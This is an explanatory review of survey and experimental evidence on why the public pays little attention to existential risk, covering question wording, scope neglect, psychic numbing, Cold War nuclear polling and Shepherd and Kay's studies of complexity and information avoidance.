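# Do scale and complexity explain why the public pays little attention to existential risk? The survey evidence

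## What is being explained, and how surveys measure it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Public opinion about such risks looks inconsistent. Most people say that preventing extinction matters when they are asked directly. In a July 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies in the US and China, found similar views about extinction in general, though people counted it as one important issue among several. But when pollsters ask Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list of answers, they mostly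 mention the economy and inflation, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, which covers 10,492 respondents since 2023. Few people appear to look into the subject, either.

A forum post from late 2011 proposed that the bigger and more complicated a problem seems, the less people want to learn about it and the more they leave it to the government. Whether a survey supports this depends on what "big" and "complicated" mean and which reaction the survey measured.

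### Extinction, scale and complexity

The definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) treats extinction as one of four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples that a definition based on extinction would miss, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level for good. She also points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. Most surveys ask only about extinction. If they find that people are unconcerned about it, we can infer little about how people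 would react to the prospect of permanent tyranny.

Perceived scale is how large a respondent takes a problem to be. That could mean its prevalence (the number or share of people who have it now), the harm to each of them, or the total loss, which in simple cases is the number of people multiplied by the harm to each. An illness that takes one day from each of ten million people and an accident that takes 30 years from each of a thousand people do about the same total damage (some 27,000 and 30,000 years), but few people would call them the same kind of problem.

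These quantities differ most for extinction. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, whereas he saw it between the two wars. Killing the last 1% adds only a hundredth of the population to the death toll, and the harm to each victim is the same, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, that would amount to at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Prevalence hardly applies to extinction, because nobody has it now in the way that people have diabetes or debts. This is a reason for caution when applying a study of common problems to extinction.

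Two findings discussed later concern different kinds of scale. Scope neglect means placing hardly more value on preventing a large harm than on preventing a small one. In the big-problem paradox, people who learn that a problem is common judge it less harmful to each person who has it. Neither finding is about probability, which Bostrom treats as a separate part of a risk's seriousness, so someone who ignores extinction because they think it very unlikely has not misjudged its scale.

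Perceived complexity is similarly ambiguous. Respondents who call an issue complex may mean that they don't understand it, or that it has many interacting causes and remedies that set people's goals against each other. The survey question "how complex is this issue?" doesn't distinguish between the two. Most people can't follow the mathematics of an asteroid's orbit, but the threat has one cause and almost everyone would want it stopped. Traffic congestion is complex in the second sense because every remedy has opponents, even though any driver understands the problem. Much of the academic writing on existential risk also uses the second sense. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), for instance, look beyond the hazard itself to society's vulnerabilities and exposure, and suggest that these may contribute most to the risk when a complex system such as civilisation collapses.

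### What people can do with a problem besides worry about it

"Attention" can refer to at least six outcomes. Concern is how worried people say they are when an interviewer names the problem. Salience is how readily the problem comes to mind unprompted, or how high it ranks beside others. Priority for public spending is a view about how to spend other people's money as well as one's own. Willingness to learn is a stated or observed readiness to take in information, while information avoidance is an active wish not to know. Action is what a person does about the problem, such as donating, voting or writing letters.

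One person can score very differently on each. Take Ruth, an invented respondent in Britain:

| Outcome | What the survey asks | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about human extinction, from 1 to 7? | 6 |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? (own words) | Hospital waiting times |
| Priority for public spending | How would you divide £100 of tax money among ten causes? | £3 for preventing extinction |
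| Willingness to learn | Would you like to read a two-page article about it now? | No |
| Information avoidance | Would you give up £1 of your fee to be spared the article? | No |
| Action | Have you given money or written to your MP about it this year? | No |

A pollster would report a worried public from Ruth's first answer and an oblivious one from her second alone. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed decades of research and treated beliefs, feelings and actions separately. Its typical citizen, like Ruth, voiced concern when asked but seldom thought about nuclear war and did nothing.

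Salience is the hardest of the six to measure. Researchers usually use the "most important problem" question, but Wlezien (2003) argues in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that this confuses how much an issue matters to someone with how far present conditions fall short of what they want. In his model, a person multiplies the two for every issue and names the issue with the highest product. Suppose Ruth gives hospital waiting times a weight of 0.5 and a shortfall of 8, for a product of 4, and extinction a weight of 0.3 and a shortfall of 7, for a product of 2.1. She names waiting times. If hospitals improve and that shortfall drops to 4, the product falls to 2 and she names extinction instead (provided nothing else scores higher), though her view of extinction hasn't changed. Likewise, a bout of inflation can push extinction out of the answers without anyone caring less about it.

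Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave strikingly similar answers whether they were asked for the most important "issue" or the most important "problem", and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing. The answers also don't measure spending priorities. PoliSciData's *Most Important Problems Fall Short of Policy Preferences* describes a study that compared the two in US and British data and challenged the practice of inferring one from the other.

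Willingness to learn probably correlates somewhat with salience. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that people think more often about the issues they find personally important and seek out more information on them. But believing that a topic deserves attention is much weaker than finding it personally important. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,031 US adults in March 2026 and found that far fewer called themselves highly informed about key news topics than called it crucial to keep up with them.

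Not paying attention to information is also different from actively avoiding it. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and would turn it down even if getting it took no money or time. Skipping it to save attention for other things does not qualify. The clearest evidence of active avoidance comes from people who pay to stay ignorant. In one experiment the paper describes, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they carried the milder of two herpes viruses, and 16% did so for the more feared one. Ruth is merely uninterested and would not give up even a pound to avoid finding out.

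Other fields define information avoidance differently. The psychologist Sweeny and her co-authors include any behaviour meant to prevent or delay getting information that is available but possibly unwelcome. In *Information avoidance*, Hicks, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) reviewed the term across disciplines and found no settled definition. Their own is broader still and includes practices that only reduce the intensity of information. They also describe an earlier scheme that separates avoidance from stopping once one has learned enough and from reducing information overload.

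The narrow definition matters most here because the 2011 explanation assumes that people have a motive for not paying attention. It is based on system justification, the theory that people are motivated to see the institutions they depend on as legitimate and competent. Someone protecting that belief has a reason not to read about a threat the government may be mishandling. The theory isn't needed to explain why someone doesn't read about the threat because they are busy.

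### Open and closed questions

An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list of answers to choose from. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, compares Gallup's open question, "What is the most important problem facing the country today?", with a closed version, "Which of the following problems is the most important one facing the country today?" Pew Research Center (2026) used the open form in July 2026, when it gave some respondents a one-line text box and asked which issue they would most like congressional candidates to talk about.

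Whether a question is open or offers a list of answers can change the result a great deal. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that after the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of people who heard a list of five issues picked the economy as the one that had mattered most to their vote, compared with 35% of people who got no list. Of those without a list, 43% named something outside the five, compared with 8% of those who heard the list. Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones, so pollsters usually put open questions near the start.

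The gap also appears in questions about extinction. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked people to write down three likely causes of extinction and estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. About 17% had chosen it from a YouGov list the year before. The comparison is rough because most YouGov respondents seem to have ticked only two items, but that should have lowered YouGov's figure for AI. Elsey and Moss guess that people may not have thought of AI until they saw it on a list, or may have thought of it but felt silly writing it down.

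So an open question can miss a concern that people hold. Still, an experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that, on balance, the answers reflect people's important concerns. A closed question has the opposite weakness: it can lead people to form an opinion they did not have before they were asked.

*Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,288 people in Germany for their view of 14 organisations, six of them invented. Without a "don't know" button, about 85% of respondents gave an opinion of the nonexistent "Environmental Court", and most of those opinions were favourable. With the button, under two thirds gave one. People were evidently judging the name, because the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name doesn't indicate what it does, drew opinions from about 40% without the button and 8% with it.

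Studies disagree about how much thought respondents give to questions on unfamiliar issues. *Fictitious issues revisited* concluded that respondents work out what a question probably means and answer on that basis. Andersen and colleagues found that quick answers were more likely to be pseudo-opinions, which suggests that these respondents only glanced at the wording. In experiments on a real law that few Americans knew much about, the USA Patriot Act, *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found that support varied greatly with simple changes in the question.

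"Should reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority?" contains many such cues, since it mentions the worst thing that could happen and proposes preventing it. Pew also warns that some respondents, especially less informed ones, tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Question format may therefore explain part of the puzzle, since the high figures come from closed questions and the low ones from open questions.

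### Reading the numbers

An invented experiment illustrates most of the statistics used later. A researcher gives 100 people a plain account of some risk and another 100 a tangled account, then asks everyone to rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they are to learn more. The plain group averages 4.6 and the tangled group 4.0. Whether that 0.6-point gap is large depends on how much scores vary within each group. **Cohen's d** divides the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their group's average. If the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.4, a randomly chosen reader of the plain account would be more willing to learn more than a randomly chosen reader of the tangled one only about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

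A **regression coefficient** says how much the outcome differs, on average, for each one-unit difference in a predictor, with any other predictors in the model held fixed. Say the researcher also has people rate the risk's complexity from 1 to 7 and gets

willingness = 5.5 − 0.3 × complexity.

Someone who rates the complexity at 2 has a predicted willingness of 4.9, and someone who rates it at 6 has 3.7. How to read a coefficient depends on the predictor's unit. In the survey by Elsey and Moss, the coefficient for age on mentioning climate change was −0.07 per five years of age, so a 20-year gap makes it −0.28. Because the outcome was yes or no, this is a change in the log-odds. It would lower a 58% chance of mentioning climate change to about 51%.

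**Moderation** is when one variable changes the strength of another variable's effect. For example, the tangled account might lower willingness by 1.0 among people who trust the government but by only 0.2 among people who do not. Trust would then moderate the effect, and a paper would report the difference of 0.8 as an "interaction". A variable can also affect an outcome without moderating another variable's effect. In the German survey, the "don't know" button sharply reduced pseudo-opinions but did not change the link between quick answers and pseudo-opinions.

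**Mediation** is when an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose the tangled account makes people feel 0.5 points more dependent on the government, and each extra point of dependence goes with 0.4 points less willingness to learn. The indirect effect is 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, a third of the total drop of 0.6. This estimate is less reliable than it looks because the researcher randomly assigned the accounts but not the feelings of dependence, so the link between dependence and willingness to learn is only a correlation.

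A correlation does not show what causes what. If people who find a risk complex also avoid reading about it, the complexity may have put them off. But they may instead find it complex because they never read about it, or a third factor, such as little schooling or a long working day, may cause both. Fiske met the same problem with nuclear anxiety, which was correlated with low self-esteem and a lack of social support. The anxiety might make people vulnerable, or vulnerable people might fixate on the bomb.

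Random assignment removes this doubt, because the two groups initially differ only by chance. But a complicated account is probably also longer and duller than a plain one, so readers who choose not to continue may be reacting to the prose rather than the complexity.

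## 1984 to 2010: early accounts of why very large problems draw a weak response

Long before the 2011 forum post, psychologists were asking why big problems paralyse people. In *Small Wins* (1984), the organisational theorist Karl Weick blamed the way people define social problems. He argued that campaigners stress the scale of a problem to spur people to act, but that this leaves people less able to think about the problem or act on it.

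He had two mechanisms in mind. One is that people can only keep track of so many causes and effects at once, a limit known as bounded rationality. In his account of hunger, farmers grow more food, which takes more energy for machinery, fertiliser and transport. That raises the price of energy and therefore of food, until the poor can't afford it. Few people can keep track of such a loop, let alone see where to break it.

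The other mechanism is arousal, roughly how keyed up a person is. Weick relied on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that performance improves as arousal rises, then declines past a certain point, and that the decline starts sooner on difficult tasks. Highly aroused people notice fewer details, fall back on whatever they learned first and mistake new situations for familiar ones. Calling a problem serious therefore helps only people who already know what to do about it, such as a trained fire crew, and not those who still have to work out a solution, such as an architect trying to design a safer building.

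Weick recommended pursuing small wins, which are concrete, finished results of moderate importance. For example, William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had a mandate to clean up everything. He set most of it aside and began by suing five cities over water pollution under an obscure 80-year-old law. The quick progress that followed gave the agency a basis for further work.

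Weick ran no experiment. He drew on earlier laboratory work on arousal and acknowledged that support was mixed for one of its main claims, that arousal narrows attention. The rest of his evidence was a collection of successes, including Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members aim to stay sober for one day, and the Pittsburgh Steelers, who won 59 of 60 games against losing teams but only 29 of 55 against winning ones. These cases make the strategy plausible, but they don't show that people think worse about a problem when someone describes it as large, because nobody gave comparable groups a large and a small description of the same problem.

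The theory is also hard to apply to existential risk. It doesn't separate scale from complexity. The causes of hunger, in Weick's example, are tangled together, but they would be just as tangled in one small country. The theory also allows for two opposite kinds of inaction. Most of the paper is about people who are too agitated to think clearly, but Weick adds that people who feel powerless can become detached, which lowers arousal and leaves them passive. He assumed that most people feel intensely about social problems most of the time, and conceded that this was a simplification. The assumption seems to have been wrong for nuclear war, the largest problem that pollsters were asking about in 1984.

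### Nuclear war in the polls

Americans in the early 1980s knew how destructive a nuclear war would be. By 1983 about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s, according to the surveys that Fiske reviewed. The average respondent put the chance of such a war within their lifetime at one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. Fiske points out that people were in effect giving themselves a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, odds that would badly upset most cancer patients. Yet they seldom worried or acted, though 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

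Fiske's explanation was that they didn't expect anything they did to matter. Antinuclear activists differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent the war but that they could live through it. These are correlations, and taking part in a campaign may persuade people that campaigning works. Still, the review found that people who saw nuclear war as both very severe and very likely were more inclined to join antinuclear activity, which counts against the idea that a bigger threat discourages people from acting.

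On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Researchers ran dozens of studies around the broadcast, which was close to a natural experiment. People thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks, whether or not they had seen the film, and they became more pessimistic about surviving one. Their views on arms control and their sense of whether they could influence events didn't change. But some viewers rang a toll-free number given on television or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, and Fiske reports that they were mainly looking for information.

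The calls are the closest thing in this literature to an observed measure of willingness to learn, and they increased after a film's frightening portrayal of an enormous disaster. They are weak evidence about the public because the callers were a self-selected part of a vast audience, and the film came with heavy press coverage and a number to call.

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan had introduced the theory of nuclear winter in the Sunday supplement *Parade*. After describing a dark and frozen planet, he suggested that readers write two letters, one to the US president and one to the Soviet leader. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, remarks on the mismatch in size between the problem and the proposed solution. He also finds that the public's sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the article and the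 film appeared.

Powell draws on a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman that helps to separate worry from despair, two reactions that a single question about "nuclear anxiety" would mix. They analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and found that the two attitudes were unrelated. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in government and social issues than their classmates, while those who thought that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not pull through tended to be less interested.

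The findings about the despairing students are the best evidence from this period for the view that an overwhelming threat makes people turn away. But these students were also more likely to feel worthless, cut off from their communities and dissatisfied with life, so unhappiness may have caused both their bleak forecast and their lack of interest in politics.

None of this measures how readily nuclear war came to mind. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) studied that at the time in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, and Krosnick returned to the wording of such questions with other colleagues in 2009. The usual "most important problem" question covers only the country today, so answers to it are unlikely to include a future danger to the whole world. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 Americans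 to one of four open questions and recorded the first problem each person named.

| What the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
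| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% | 2% |

The wording had hidden a great deal of concern about the environment but very little about nuclear weapons. Each group had just over 200 people, so 3% is about six. The survey took place nearly two decades after the Cold War, and concern about nuclear weapons would surely have been higher in 1983. But the comparison shows that people who are asked about the world's future don't automatically mention every global, future danger.

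Researchers have not steadily tracked the public's reactions since then, either. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles published after the Cold War, many of them one-off studies. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, still describes the public as thinking little about nuclear weapons and knowing little about them.

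### Scope neglect and the oil-pond birds

Economists studying smaller threats could vary their size, which the nuclear surveys could not do. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to price the damage using contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells. The company funded research into whether the method worked. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) started from the requirement that people should offer more to prevent a large loss than a small one.

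In May and June 1991 the researchers recruited 1,205 people at two shopping malls in Georgia. Each person read about migratory waterfowl (often misreported as seabirds) that died after landing in ponds of waste oil. The researchers asked how much each person's household would pay, through higher prices, for wire-net covers that would keep the birds out of the ponds. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Later authors usually quote the average offers as $80, $78 and $88.

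A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount people offered to pay by a tenth. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test easily. A companion experiment comparing the prevention of small oil spills with the prevention of all spills gave similar results. The researchers had to discard 29% of the answers about birds, mostly because people named no figure or objected to the exercise, but other ways of cleaning the data didn't change the conclusion.

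The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made a similar claim some years earlier. He reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than the fish in one small part of the province. He and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that such people are buying moral satisfaction, and that a small good cause provides about as much of it as a large one. Kahneman and other colleagues later proposed that a respondent pictures a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, not the number of birds, and sets a price on the feeling that image evokes.

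Many economists disagreed. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) calculated from Kahneman's graph that people had offered about 50% more for all of Ontario, not "only slightly" more. Carson also counted over 30 tests that had compared separate groups of respondents, and argued that careful surveys can generally avoid insensitivity to scope. Where it does appear, he suspected that the questionnaire was at fault. Respondents may doubt that anyone will deliver the larger programme, or the two programmes may look the same to them. If a survey describes a plan to buy a habitat to protect two of the five endangered species living there, people may reasonably assume that the other three will benefit as well.

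The bird survey is open to an objection of this kind. Its questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of all the waterfowl, and the three shares were much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2%. Someone who cared about the survival of the species rather than about individual birds would have seen little difference between the three shares.

Each side had an interest in the outcome. Exxon stood to pay less if the method failed, although the researchers say Exxon didn't influence their choice of topics or methods. Carson had led the valuation study that Alaska commissioned after the spill. Later tests haven't settled the matter. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) reports that when separate groups valued a smaller and a larger set of species, the group valuing the larger set offered significantly more. People who valued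 both sets didn't offer significantly more for the larger one, which surprised the researchers. Whitehead (2024) was still disputing a related test with Desvousges and two co-authors more than 30 years after the mall interviews.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether people offer more for a larger benefit from how much more they offer. Carson stresses that economic theory predicts only that people won't pay less for more, not how much more they should pay. It would be absurd to expect a shopper in Georgia to offer $8,000 instead of $80. In a study by Carson and Robert Mitchell, a 600-fold difference in the risk from drinking water raised the average offer about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. That increase is consistent with the theory, but it is very small for a 600-fold difference. Here, scope neglect only has to mean a weak response of this kind.

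Scope neglect only partly supports the 2011 forum post's explanation, though. That explanation requires attention to fall as problems grow, whereas scope neglect implies that it levels off, so that extinction gets about as much attention as a much smaller disaster. The Georgia shoppers offered no less for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, and an offer of $80 isn't a sign of indifference.

### One victim and many

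The psychologist Paul Slovic made the stronger claim that feeling can fade as the number of victims rises. He called this psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used for survivors of Hiroshima. In a 1997 study by Slovic and three colleagues, people imagined running a foundation with $10 million to spend on a medical treatment and stated the fewest lives the treatment would have to save to be worth funding. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. These answers imply that people valued saving 9,000 lives from the smaller disease as much as saving 100,000 from the larger one.

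The result shows that people respond to the proportion of victims saved as well as to the number. This probably does not weaken support for preventing extinction, since a programme that prevented extinction would save everybody, the highest possible proportion. But a programme that cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% might look feeble when judged by proportion, even though the expected number of lives saved is enormous.

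A related finding, the identifiable victim effect, is that people give more to help one identified person than to help a large number of anonymous ones. In its best-known demonstration, from 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 for completing a questionnaire and then showed them a charity appeal. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to reduce sympathy for the girl.

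Later studies have found little support for the effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.1, or half of what researchers conventionally call small. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed that literature and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not null ones. They then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found essentially no difference between the appeals. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, so the original result might still hold when people give real money, as they did in 2007. But little evidence now supports the effect as a general account of why the public neglects large problems.

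The appeals weren't a clean test of scale anyway, because one gave a victim's name, face and story while the other gave figures. A better test varies only the number of victims, for instance by showing either one named child or eight. A 2019 meta-analysis by Marcus Butts and colleagues did find that people helped less, on average, when there were more victims, although publication bias may have inflated that estimate too.

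Researchers still use the concept of psychic numbing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, lists it among the mechanisms that increase support for nuclear strikes. The same experiments found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose, so they were evidently not numb to those numbers. People's responses may depend as much on who would die as on the number of deaths.

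All this work is about how strongly people feel for a given number of victims, whereas the big-problem paradox is about how much harm people think each victim suffers.

### Yudkowsky's extension to extinction

In 2008 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied these findings to extinction. His chapter "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It reviewed about ten biases, and its discussion of scope neglect drew on the studies of oil-pond birds, Ontario lakes and drinking water. Yudkowsky reasoned that if people feel hardly any difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000, they won't feel the difference between a disaster that kills millions and one that kills everyone.

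He also suggested that extinction puts people into a different mode of thinking, in which someone who would never hurt a child wonders aloud whether humanity deserves to survive. He offered this as a personal observation, with no data. If he was right, people treat extinction differently from other large disasters, which scope neglect alone would not lead us to expect. Surveys of moral judgments about extinction began to test this only in the following decade.

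Bystander apathy, another bias in the chapter, may be closer to the 2011 idea. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but when three people sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. The smoke was the same in both cases, so neither its scale nor its complexity explains the difference. A threat to all of humanity has billions of bystanders, so people may leave it to others even if they understand how large it is.

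Yudkowsky extrapolated from studies of how much people would pay to protect birds, lakes and tap water. Weick wrote about how well people solve problems, and Slovic mostly about sympathy and donations. No one had yet described the same threat to two groups, making it sound larger or more complicated to one of them, and compared how much each group wanted to read about it.

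## 2011 and 2012: experiments on complexity, trust in government and the wish not to know

Shepherd and Kay made that kind of comparison for complexity, but not for scale, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*. The 2011 forum post relied on this paper, which appeared online in November 2011 and in print in 2012. It reports five studies of what people do when a social issue is too complex for them to understand.

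The two psychologists open with Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which Gore rides a mechanical lift up the side of a graph to show how far carbon dioxide levels may climb. In a single sentence, they say he conveys both the magnitude of the problem and its complexity. But the lift ride only shows that a number is large, which doesn't make the chemistry of the atmosphere any harder to follow. The experiments are about complexity, and none varied how many people a problem affects or how badly.

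Shepherd and Kay were puzzled that people know so little about issues that plainly matter to them. In one survey they cite, 89% of respondents worried about rising fuel costs, yet nearly 40% could not identify a fossil fuel. In another, 54% of American adults did not know what a subprime mortgage was, shortly after such mortgages had helped cause a recession. Shepherd and Kay predicted that many people who feel ignorant about an important issue would avoid learning about it.

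### From confusion to avoidance

In their explanation, people who can't follow an issue feel helpless and come to depend on the government to deal with it. This dependence makes them trust the government more, so they avoid information that might damage that trust. A headline such as "Recession is Over, but the Future is Still Grim" is an obvious threat, but even "Tracking the US Economy" might lead to an article about official incompetence. Avoiding the information keeps them confused, so the process can repeat.

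Shepherd and Kay based the step from dependence to trust on system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. The step is surprising, since people might be expected to watch anyone they depend on more closely. The motive to defend existing institutions is often unconscious, according to *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, published by ISSEP, a society for existential psychology. *On Social Stability and Social Change* adds that the motive isn't always active. It is stronger when something threatens the system, and when people depend on the system, can't leave it, or have little control over their own lives.

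Kay and other colleagues had already tested the link with dependence in experiments published in 2009. People made to feel more dependent on their country or university became more supportive of its funding decisions.

The chain also draws on compensatory control theory, which Kay and four colleagues set out in 2008. According to this theory, people find randomness distressing, so when they lose control over their own lives they take comfort in believing that something else, such as God or the government, is in control. Someone can believe the government is in control without thinking it legitimate, as they might under a dictator. Shepherd and Kay used both ideas and added the prediction that people protect their comforting belief by staying ignorant.

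### Jargon and trust

In Study 1, 48 Canadian students each received a chocolate bar for reading about two obscure experimental technologies, Plasma Toroid Fusion and Electrodynamic Fusion. Half read plain descriptions and half read technical ones. On a nine-point scale, readers of the technical version rated their understanding at 3.28 on average, compared with 5.24 for readers of the plain version. They also had more trust in the Canadian agencies that would manage the technologies (6.31 versus 5.39).

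That gap is a somewhat larger than medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.61). Its p-value was .04, below the conventional .05 threshold for significance. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

The result may reflect reasonable deference to experts rather than a psychological defence. The questionnaire described the agencies as staffed by scientists, politicians and policymakers, among others. A student who has just failed to understand a fusion reactor may conclude that scientists should deal with it.

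Study 2 partly answered this objection. Another 46 students read a plain or a technical account of cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from plant fibre. Those who read the technical account again trusted the agencies more (5.37 compared with 4.53, d = 0.61). They also looked more favourably on letting politicians, advised by scientists and engineers, make the final decisions on energy (4.17 compared with 3.37, d = 0.64). Respect for expertise does not obviously explain the second result. Still, 4.17 is below the midpoint of the scale, so even these students, on average, disliked leaving the decision to politicians.

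The researchers also tested whether dependence explained the extra trust. They showed the students pictures of two characters, labelled "public" and "government", and asked how well each picture represented their relationship. Students who had read the technical account gave higher ratings to five pictures in which the public depended on the government (5.13 compared with 4.28). Students who rated those pictures higher also tended to trust the government more, and the indirect effect through dependence was statistically significant. But the pictures were about the public as a whole, so a student could rate them highly without feeling personally dependent.

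### Forty years of oil, or 240

Study 3 was the first of the five to ask whether people wanted to know more, and the only one to measure perceived complexity without manipulating it. Shepherd and Kay recruited 163 Americans online and asked how far they agreed with statements such as that managing energy resources was "above my head". Everyone then read a short passage about the country's oil supply. Half read that 240 years of recoverable oil remained, and the other half read that only 40 years remained and that the strain would come much sooner.

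Shepherd and Kay then measured avoidance with four questions, such as whether people would rather not know how serious the problem was. They worded the questions to capture an active wish not to know, which comes close to information avoidance in the narrow sense. They acknowledged, though, that the questions covered only bad news.

Among people who read that the shortage was near, those who found energy more complex were more inclined to avoid the subject. A difference of one standard deviation in perceived complexity was associated with an average difference of 0.41 standard deviations in avoidance. Among those who read that the shortage was centuries away, this standardised coefficient was 0.12 and not significant.

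Shepherd and Kay concluded that complexity puts people off the problems that most need their attention. That conclusion depends on the difference between the two coefficients, for which the evidence is weak. The paper treats the difference as significant, but the reported t statistic of 1.95 corresponds to a p-value of about .053, just above the usual .05 threshold. The researchers also did not manipulate how complex energy seemed to participants, so a lack of interest in energy might explain both why people said it was above their head and why they said they would rather not hear about it.

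The nearness of the shortage made almost no difference by itself (a coefficient of 0.06), so the study doesn't support the idea that a more alarming problem drives people away in general. At most, it may drive away people who find the subject complicated, though the effect of urgency in that group had a p-value of .057.

### Headlines about the recession

Study 4 took place in early 2011, while the American economy was still recovering from the financial crisis. Some of its 197 American participants read a simple account of how the economy works, taken from a blog. The rest read part of a chapter from an economics book, which described the economy as a complex, nonlinear dynamic system. All participants rated how directly the recession affected them.

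Participants then rated their interest in nine article titles. Three were positive ("Economy: The Worst is Behind Us"), three were negative ("7 Problems That Could Derail the Global Recovery") and three were vague ("Update on the US Economy"). Participants were told that some people would later have to read one of the articles and that these ratings would help to choose it. Shepherd and Kay reversed the ratings, so that low interest counted as avoidance. They count this as a behavioural measure, but nobody had a chance to refuse to read, and a low rating may only mean that someone found a title dull. Nine other questions asked more directly about wanting to avoid economic news.

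People hit harder by the recession were more interested in the negative articles if they had read the simple account, but not if they had read the complex one. The table shows how the complex account changed avoidance for people who felt much more or much less affected than average (one standard deviation above and below the mean).

| What people could avoid | Strongly affected by the recession | Little affected by the recession |
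|---|---|---|
| Negative articles | More avoidance (d = 0.34) | Less avoidance (d = 0.32) |
| Vague articles | More avoidance (d = 0.35) | No clear change (d = 0.06) |
| Positive articles | No clear change (d = 0.17) | Not reported |
| Economic news in general | More avoidance (d = 0.36) | Less avoidance (d = 0.29) |

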